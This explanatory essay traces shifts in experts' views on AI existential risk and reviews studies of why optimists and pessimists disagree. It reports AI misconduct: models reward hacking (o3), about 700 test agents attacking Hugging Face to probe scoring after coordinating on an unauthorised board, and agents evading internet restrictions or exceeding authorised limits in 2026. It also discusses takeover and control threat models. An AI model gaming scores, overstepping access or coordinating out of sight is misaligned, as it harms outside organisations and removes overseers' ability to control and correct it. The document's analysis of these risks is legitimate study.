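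Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had changed his view of timing because of what the systems could do, but he changed his view of correctability because of the arguments. According to TIME, adjusting took him all winter and much of the spring. He thought that researchers resist such conclusions because they want to believe their work does good. He wrote that he could not dismiss the danger when he thought of his 20-month-old grandchild, but he also warned that bias could affect both sides, including him.

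Hofstadter's change looks the most abrupt. In June 2022 he wrote in the *Economist* that GPT-3 was clueless, citing a world record it had given him for walking across the English Channel. In an interview that became widely known a year later, he said machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people. He was torn between expecting this in five years and in 20. He found the prospect terrifying and thought about it every day.

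Hofstadter had not believed that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. A language model does compute each word in a single pass, but that word then becomes part of the input for the next one, which creates a loop through the text. He may have been right that thinking needs loops but wrong that they have to be inside the network.

Hofstadter's fear was older than the interview. In a 2014 talk at Google, he said he was terrified by EMI, a program that imitated Chopin so well that many listeners at a music school mistook its piece for real Chopin. He had worried for years that machines would surpass people, and in 2023 he decided that this was happening quickly. He still did not trust language models. The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023) reports his warning that society would damage its idea of truth if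 it treated systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities.

Someone who comes to expect superhuman AI sooner can greatly raise their estimate of the danger without changing their mind about how likely people are to lose control of it. Suppose a researcher thinks superhuman AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and that people would then have a 20 percent chance of losing control of it. She puts the risk over those 20 years at 2 percent. If she raises the first figure to 80 percent after seeing GPT-4, her estimate of the risk rises to 16 percent. A colleague who makes the same change but puts the chance of losing control at 0.1 percent would raise his estimate only from 0.01 to 0.08 percent. This may be why recent chatbots alarmed Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun.

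### Moves towards less alarm

In November 2023, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *AI is easy to control*, the best-known case for calm from people who worked on the control problem. Belrose led research on interpreting neural networks at EleutherAI, an open research group, and Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

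Belrose and Pope argued that AIs are "white boxes", because developers can easily read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training calculates which small change to each number would have made the desired answer more likely, and makes all the changes at once. If part of the network were being used for a secret plan, training would tend to rebuild that part into something that improved the score. Cruder methods work on people. A fairly simple set of inborn rewards makes most people care about their families, and parents shape their children without access to their neurons. Belrose and Pope also expected models to learn human values early, because moral judgements appear throughout the training text and are simpler than the skills a takeover would require.

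The argument about secret plans is strong if the plan lowers the training score, but weaker if, as with the happiness machine, the plan doesn't affect the score until the machine has an opportunity to carry it out. Training also corrects only what the scoring can detect, which is why OpenAI's penalty for planning to cheat did not stop the cheating. But the few words of instruction that worked in Anthropic's experiment are the sort of easy control that Belrose and Pope had in mind.

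Turner described a change of mind, whereas the others were stating a position. He was first author of the 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which proved a version of the claim that most goals favour staying switched on. For example, a robot can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If someone assigns values to the four outcomes at random, in 75 percent of cases the best one requires staying on.

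Turner came to think that this had little to do with real training, which does not pick a goal at random and then produce a machine that pursues it perfectly. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become the system's goal. In March 2024, he warned readers in *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong* not to treat his own theorems as evidence about trained systems. He was right about the theorems, but the 2025 cases of reward hacking show that his claim about reward has limits, because models like o3 did pursue the score itself.

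Bengio has also regained some hope. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely various explanations and outcomes are but have no goals of its own. It could check the plans of other AIs. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that this work had made him much more optimistic. The design resembles the tool AI that Karnofsky proposed in 2012 but had lost confidence in by 2016. Bengio still has to show that companies would use such a system when agents are more profitable.

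Published changes of mind are a biased sample. A pioneer who leaves Google to warn about AI makes news around the world, while a researcher who gradually stops worrying usually just moves on to other subjects. Suppose 50 researchers become alarmed and 50 become calmer, and the public hears about one in five of the first group and one in 50 of the second. The record would show ten moves towards alarm and one towards calm. People who never change their minds don't announce it. Readers can learn from the published cases what can persuade someone, but not which way the field as a whole has moved.

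### MIRI gives up on being in time

The Singularity Institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013 and spent most of the next decade on mathematics that it hoped would help someone build a safe superintelligence. At the end of 2020 it reported that the main research programme it began in 2017 had not worked out as hoped. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem and could only try to fail with more dignity. He published this on April Fools' Day, but has said much the same since.

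In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that the institute would now put policy and public communication before research. The institute thought research on the control problem was very unlikely to succeed in time. By May it planned to use its communications to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

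MIRI, which was founded to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, now wanted governments to impose something very like the relinquishment Joy had proposed. It still believed that an AI built without a theory of safe goals would be fatal, but it no longer hoped that anyone would have the theory ready in time. The failure of MIRI's own research is a reason to doubt that others can solve the problem only if their approaches face the same difficulties. Researchers such as Shah, who expect to fix faults in each generation of systems, never relied on having such a theory.

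### Those who held their ground

Ben Goertzel answered the book in the autumn of 2025. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, quotes him conceding that "we cannot know with certainty that AGI won’t lead to human extinction", but complaining that going from there to certain death was "a tremendous failure of imagination". Goertzel had given much the same answer to the "Scary Idea". John Clark, who had been on a mailing list with Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s, agreed with nearly all of the reply.

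In 2010 Goertzel had to assemble the case for alarm himself before he could dispute it. Fifteen years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) still found no standard argument to answer and no text that the whole AI safety community accepted. They chose to answer the book by Yudkowsky and Soares because it came closest. That choice is fair to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it leaves the arguments of people like Bengio and Christiano unanswered.

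Robin Hanson has not changed his forecast, and he remains calm about it. In 2023 he argued again that a sudden takeover by one machine requires a series of unlikely events, including owners who fail to notice that their system has improved enormously and changed its goals. But he does not expect people to stay in charge for ever. A host at Info-Tech Research Group introduced him as someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace humans, "almost certainly as a species". Hanson thinks of future AIs as our descendants, and every generation has had descendants whose values it would have found strange. Someone who accepts this can agree with most of Yudkowsky's prediction about who will run the world without being alarmed. The comparison is less comforting for people alive at the time if AIs replace them within a few years, since children usually take longer to replace their parents.

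Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. In September 2026 he told the French magazine *Alliancy* that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His claim is about when and how such intelligence might be built. In 2019 he had relied mostly on engineers to give machines sensible objectives, and those safeguards would still matter if someone built it using the approach he considers viable.

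### Four old Extropians in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to argue about superintelligence, as they had on the Extropians list in the late 1990s. Sandberg is a neuroscientist and futurist who spent many years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Vita-More is a designer and a leading transhumanist. Vita-More's *AI and Human Change* (2025) had invited people on the old list's successor to an unscripted talk among "longtime friends" that was not meant to reach consensus. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) summarises and quotes the recording, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports it from the point of view of someone who calls himself "unapologetically" pro-AI.

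More's views had changed the least. In 2025 he was still arguing against a sudden singularity in two newsletter essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*. In the debate he said that language models were running short of good training data and had not done anything truly novel. The second claim was questionable even then, and it became hard to defend later in 2026, when OpenAI's models solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve.

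More also argued that anyone who counts the risk of building AGI must count the risk of not building it, since everybody is dying of old age and AGI might prevent it. Goertzel had made the same point in 2010 about his grandmother. Ageing kills about 40 million people a year, so if AGI would end those deaths, about 400 million people would die during a ten-year delay who could have been saved. Extinction would kill about eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks a delay would lower it by far more than that, while More thinks the danger was never so large. Yudkowsky himself told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences".

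The predictions differ partly over how varied an AI's goals would be. The critic More could not see why many AIs with different training would all turn against people, or why they wouldn't settle for results that were good enough. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would treat people much as a machine with one would. That follows if none of the thousand gives any weight to human welfare. But language models learn from an immense amount of human writing, so he needs a separate argument that they would not pick up any friendly objectives from it.

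His reason was that developers can't see what they have built. He considers any "black box" method of making a superintelligence fatal, and language models are black boxes in his sense because nobody understands why they do what they do. Belrose and Pope had called the same systems white boxes because developers can read and alter all the numbers in them. Both descriptions are accurate. People can change a network very precisely to improve its score without knowing what else they have changed, so the useful question is whether a better score is enough. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project objects that the metaphors of black boxes and paperclips leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems, and treat a possible disaster as inevitable.

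Sandberg stood between the two. He preferred several imperfect safeguards, which he compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If five safeguards each independently miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 100,000 gets through all of them. But if 1 percent of a clever machine's attacks use a trick that works against all five, at least one in 100 gets through. Sandberg admitted that the safeguards would eventually fail and thought the practical question was how many layers people could add. For the near term, he was more worried about people using AI to make biological weapons.

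Yudkowsky's views had changed the most, and they were still changing. He said that watching how people handled black-box AI had made him "much more pessimistic", to the point that he no longer trusted them even with a transparent design. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centres of any country that broke it. More replied that enforcing a ban might take a worldwide authoritarian government. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who shares many of Yudkowsky's premises, has a related fear. In a four-hour debate announced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, he argued that a pause would make a single superintelligence more likely to end up in control of everything, which he regards as the greatest danger.

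Yudkowsky still has a form of his teenage enthusiasm for enhancing minds. In 2026 he had "some hope" for only one route, raising human intelligence, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay friendly as they become smarter. The recording suggests that he was sceptical of merging with AI and more hopeful about improving people, although Mindplex reports him as sceptical of the latter. He even accepted Sandberg's old idea of copying human minds into computers, provided that a hundred very paranoid copies improved one copy at a time and watched for changes.

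Faster progress alarms some people and encourages others. Giulio Prisco, who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, used to find its forecasts unrealistically optimistic. In the introduction to Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, he writes that the AI revolution has made him far more optimistic about rapid progress. Like Hinton, he changed his mind about how fast progress would come, and for much the same reason, but he was delighted by the prospect.

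### The incidents of 2026

Six months after the January debate, both sides had something more concrete to argue about. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's security tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

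Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. People could stop the agents once they knew, as LeCun would expect, but they found out a week after the attack had ended, the delay Wiener warned about in 1960. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations, during badly configured tests.

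OpenAI responded by suspending part of its training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the companies' pace of development, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever others did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

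This was a change of policy more than of belief. Amodei had told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no bomb to defuse, but by 2016 he was the first author of a well-known paper on AI safety problems. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer stop alone without a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's proposal in September is consistent with that, since a coordinated slowdown would not require any company to stop alone. It would also suit the companies with the leading models, Anthropic and OpenAI.

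Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei's conclusion about the industry as a whole. He had called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and on 15 September 2026 he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. LeCun's view of language models was also unchanged when he gave it two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

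None of the changes of belief in the table came mainly from misbehaviour, even though it is better evidence about goals and correction than a high test score. Most of these changes happened before systems had misbehaved on this scale. The July attack also fits what several people already expected. Yudkowsky could see it as a machine pursuing a score in ways nobody intended, while an optimist could see it as faulty security that engineers would now repair.

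The repairs did not hold for long. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company again paused work on its most capable models. Eight days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shah had hoped that researchers would catch such faults before release, and here they could because the model overstepped its limits during testing.

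## What do studies say about why the two sides disagree?

People who announce a change of mind are a small and biased sample, so researchers have looked for other ways to find out what divides the two sides, such as analyzing the arguments people make in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this with Lex Fridman's podcast, on which he talks to scientists, entrepreneurs and others for two or three hours at a time. They posted the first version in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

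One study used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI and extract 1,943 conclusions about its risks and effects, and the premises behind them. It sorted the premises into five types, partly because people settle disputes about each type differently.

| Type of premise | Example from the podcast | What might settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | Collecting data |
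| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | Waiting for evidence |
| Cause | Good AIs can stop rogue ones | Research and tests |
| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | Agreeing on terms |
| Value | Contact with real people is better than contact with an AI | Negotiation |

Speakers often leave out a premise that seems obvious to them. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to supply. Values were the most likely to go unstated, followed by definitions.

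The conclusions included 209 about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and judged whether one person could consistently hold both. The answer was no for 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, compared with 37 percent for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for those about its effect on human relationships. Opponents in those two debates were therefore more often making claims that could both be true.

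Where two conclusions conflicted, the models looked for the premises responsible. A disagreement counted as a root if it did not depend on another one. Factual claims made up 39 percent of the premises in the existential-risk arguments but only 19 percent of the root disagreements. Claims about causes made up 29 percent of the premises and 40 percent of the roots, and forecasts made up 11 percent of the premises and 26 percent of the roots. Values made up 11 percent of the roots, also less than their share of the premises.

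One dispute about AI companions illustrates a conflict over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman found them worrying because he thought real human contact was better. He could accept all of Kuyda's measurements and still hold this view, so more data on loneliness would not settle the dispute.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

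In their main example from the existential-risk debate, Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who had collected sceptics' arguments to rebut them. The two appeared on separate episodes.

LeCun argued that superintelligence will arrive in stages. Engineers will first build systems about as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they made turbojets safer by refining them over decades. He said people can use good AIs against any that go rogue, and that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more while it rewrote itself and dealt with malicious people, with no second chance if they failed.

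The models found seven disagreements between these arguments and classified three as roots:

- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace
- whether good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that people can't recover from

The models treated the other four disagreements, including whether guardrails can be guaranteed and which analogy is better, as consequences of the one about gradual progress. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not disagree about values, since both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

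This breakdown of the disagreements is useful, but parts of it are doubtful. If Yampolskiy accepted that progress would be gradual, he would probably still distrust LeCun's guardrails, because he objects to software that rewrites itself, however slowly it arrives. The disagreements about good AIs and about countermeasures also look like a single disagreement, because Yampolskiy answers both by saying there would be no second chance.

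The two conclusions may not contradict each other, since LeCun thinks the risks are manageable and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Engineers, for example, can manage the risk of a bridge collapsing without guaranteeing that it will stand forever. LeCun and Yampolskiy may therefore disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values. Bengio suggested a difference of this kind in the 2019 Facebook exchange. If the models missed other cases like this one, the study understates the role of values.

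Relying on a single podcast causes other problems. Fridman chooses the guests, and what people say to a large audience may not be what convinced them. The 9,182 pairs also came from only 193 conclusions, so a guest who offered many conclusions could appear in hundreds of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this overlap in their margins of error, but that doesn't make the guests typical of AI researchers.

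The study's optimists are also a mixed group, and two of them might disagree with each other as much as with Yampolskiy. Ten were sceptics who argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that people will design AI without the drives that evolution gave animals, which is a reason to expect superintelligence to be safe when it comes.

The coders were language models too. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 chose between their answers or combined them. Two doctoral students then checked the arguments extracted from 30 summaries. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After changes to the system, they accepted 196 of 200 from the same summaries without reservation. This is good evidence that the models represented the summaries accurately. But the models had also written the summaries,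 and the students did not check the models' later decisions about where two arguments conflicted.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

Koçak and colleagues compared people who had mostly not replied to each other. Opponents who work together have a chance to correct misunderstandings and might end up agreeing. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, describe adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting theories design studies together to test their competing predictions. Kahneman and Hertwig had already used it to test their disagreement about the Linda experiment.

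The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people predict events, adapted the method to AI risk. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics thought the participants might not have spent long enough on the arguments, so the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

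The institute published the result in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The "concerned" group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The "skeptic" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two other experts. Most of the skeptics expected powerful AI but doubted that it would destroy humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was a 90 percent chance that by then AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 percent.

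Participants argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. On these calls, each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
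| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The two groups' estimates converged slightly, but little of this was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them.

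Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a survey afterwards, each side described the other's main arguments much as that side did itself, with one exception. When the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case, they left out its leading argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

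The choice between these two descriptions can matter more than any of the details. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with an even chance of going well. If extinction requires all five to go badly, its chance is 3 percent. If survival requires all five to go well, the chance of extinction is 97 percent. People who agree about every step can therefore reach nearly opposite estimates, depending on which outcome they expect by default.

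### The questions that divided them

Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes, events whose occurrence or absence by 2030 should change someone's estimate of the risk. The institute asked for forecasts on the best of them. The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of these.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptical: chance of the event | Sceptical: risk if it happens / if not |
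|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

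The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides the most, but only by about 5 percent. Evidence that AI could do this would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought such evidence very unlikely to emerge. Without it, the concerned group would be only a little less worried. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics had asked for, though breaking into a company is different from an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

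Progress in AI's abilities hardly affected either group's view of the risk. Sceptics were more likely than the concerned to expect AI to solve new mathematical problems, but neither group thought this would change the risk much. OpenAI's models had solved such problems by 2026, though perhaps not in the exact way the question required. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, became alarmed mainly because of what AI could do.

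Each group would change its estimate most if people it already trusted changed theirs. This is reasonable if those people know something, but it also fits the idea that people sort into camps. Sceptical superforecasters may all be waiting for one another to become alarmed.

For the period after 2030, the groups disagreed about when AI would become far more capable than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being.

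Most, but not all, of the gap is about how fast things will happen. The institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent loss of control over AI would not necessarily count. Even for the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity by 2100, the concerned group's median estimate was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

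The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about the concerned group's reliance on theory. One suggested that the group relies on theory because it predicts a break with the past, which can have no direct precedent. Another replied that this does not make long arguments more reliable. He thought an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions. His point would be more convincing if the superforecasters had earned that record on similar questions,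 but they earned it mostly by forecasting world events up to two years ahead, and nobody has a record of forecasting a century ahead.

Eight weeks of structured debate brought these 22 people only slightly closer. The institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled opinions might respond more. The debate seems to have kept hostility low, although moderators had to step in a few times. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

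### Do the experts know the arguments?

The 22 forecasters could explain each other's arguments, but most AI researchers have never spent weeks on the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a large machine-learning conference, of whom 111 replied. Field asked them how well they knew several terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

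Many respondents knew little about AI safety. In the detailed results, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (This conflicts with the abstract, which reports that only 21 percent had heard of it.) A third were equally unfamiliar with alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with these terms.

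The answers also formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a tool with no goals of its own, which people could always switch off, tended to think warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry. This is some evidence of sorting into camps, but the camps may be fairly loose, because Field counted correlations as low as 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent also thought the risks were overstated.

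Field infers that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but the worry may come before the knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also included very few safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship for people entering that field. Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the respondents, which is about ten people if all 111 gave an occupation. The published percentages fit 86 answers better, which would mean eight safety researchers.

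A researcher who has never heard the term "instrumental convergence" may still have thought about whether a robot would resist being switched off. LeCun knew the argument for instrumental convergence well in 2019 and rejected it, and the sceptical forecasters did much the same in 2023. Ignorance may be why some researchers have never become concerned, but it can't explain why the best-informed people on each side still disagree.

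### Beliefs about technological change

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the debate is mostly a philosophical disagreement about how technology changes society, and that knowing how AI works cannot settle it. They draw on the history of the idea that technological progress accelerates, and have no sample or experiment.

Fisher and Severini call one side "transformationalists", people who expect AGI to change society profoundly. Vinge and Kurzweil thought this inevitable, and Bostrom thought it very probable. The sceptics doubt it for various reasons. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

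Their best example comes from the early 20th century, when the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled and extended the pattern to technology and even to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Kurzweil later made a more careful argument of the same kind. He accepted that each technology eventually levels off but expected the next to take over, so that progress as a whole kept accelerating. Engineers can't tell from their knowledge of current computers whether a new technology will always take over.

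This explains the gap between sceptics and everyone else better than the gap between optimists and the alarmed. Fisher and Severini deliberately set aside whether AGI would be good or bad, so Kurzweil and Yudkowsky count as on the same side. The forecasting project partly fits their account, because its two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century but held very different views about how quickly the world changes. But the groups also disagreed about AI's goals, and a theory of technological progress can't resolve that disagreement.

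Fisher and Severini seem to contradict Koçak and colleagues, who treat most of the disagreement as a matter of causes and forecasts that people can study. Some of this conflict comes from how the two teams label the same beliefs. The language models classified LeCun's claim that new technologies have always led to countermeasures as factual, but Fisher and Severini could reasonably call it a philosophy of history. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The forecasters had the second kind of disagreement, over how far to trust theory. More research would help less than Koçak and colleagues suggest if the two sides interpret its results differently.

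### How far should people trust the experts?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that AI researchers did not have a good record of predicting their own field. Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive varied widely, did not converge over time, and showed no visible difference between experts and non-experts. This gives outsiders less reason to simply defer to AI researchers.

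Armstrong and colleagues also examined five famous predictions in detail. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, were the best-qualified people available, and their forecast looked like the most reliable of its time, but it was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field in the following decade, was far more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues thought he might have improved AI research if he had been less antagonistic. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's forecasts found them surprisingly good, though not as good as Kurzweil had judged them.

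Armstrong and colleagues' fifth case bears directly on the control problem: the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's early argument for instrumental convergence, made in 2008. They judged it much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, so he was not looking for reasons to dismiss the danger.

They preferred predictions based on explicit models to an expert's opinion alone, because other people can test a model's assumptions. One of their tests is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the model would still work. They applied it to Hanson's pattern of growth modes. If Europe had had little coal, industry might have started much later, and the pattern would have predicted a different date for the next speed-up in growth. Either the pattern depends heavily on accidents, or historians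 are wrong about how much accidents matter. Moore's law does better on this test, though it may depend on a free market.

More recent evidence is slightly more favorable to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 2022 forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. Experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

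This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' views on how soon AI will become very capable, but a much weaker reason to reject their low estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They had already expected powerful AI by 2100, and they said faster progress in mathematics or programming would hardly change their view of the risk. The experts also underestimated the pace of progress, so their dates need wide margins of error, even if they were closer than the superforecasters'.

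Armstrong and colleagues recommend making a prediction's hidden assumptions explicit, partly because this makes it clearer whose expertise is relevant. AI researchers are the right people to ask whether training tends to produce a machine that pursues its score. They have no special knowledge of whether companies will slow down when they see a danger, or of how hard it would be to kill everyone, which is a question for biologists and disaster specialists. No profession has any experience to draw on in judging how people would fare against a machine more capable than themselves.
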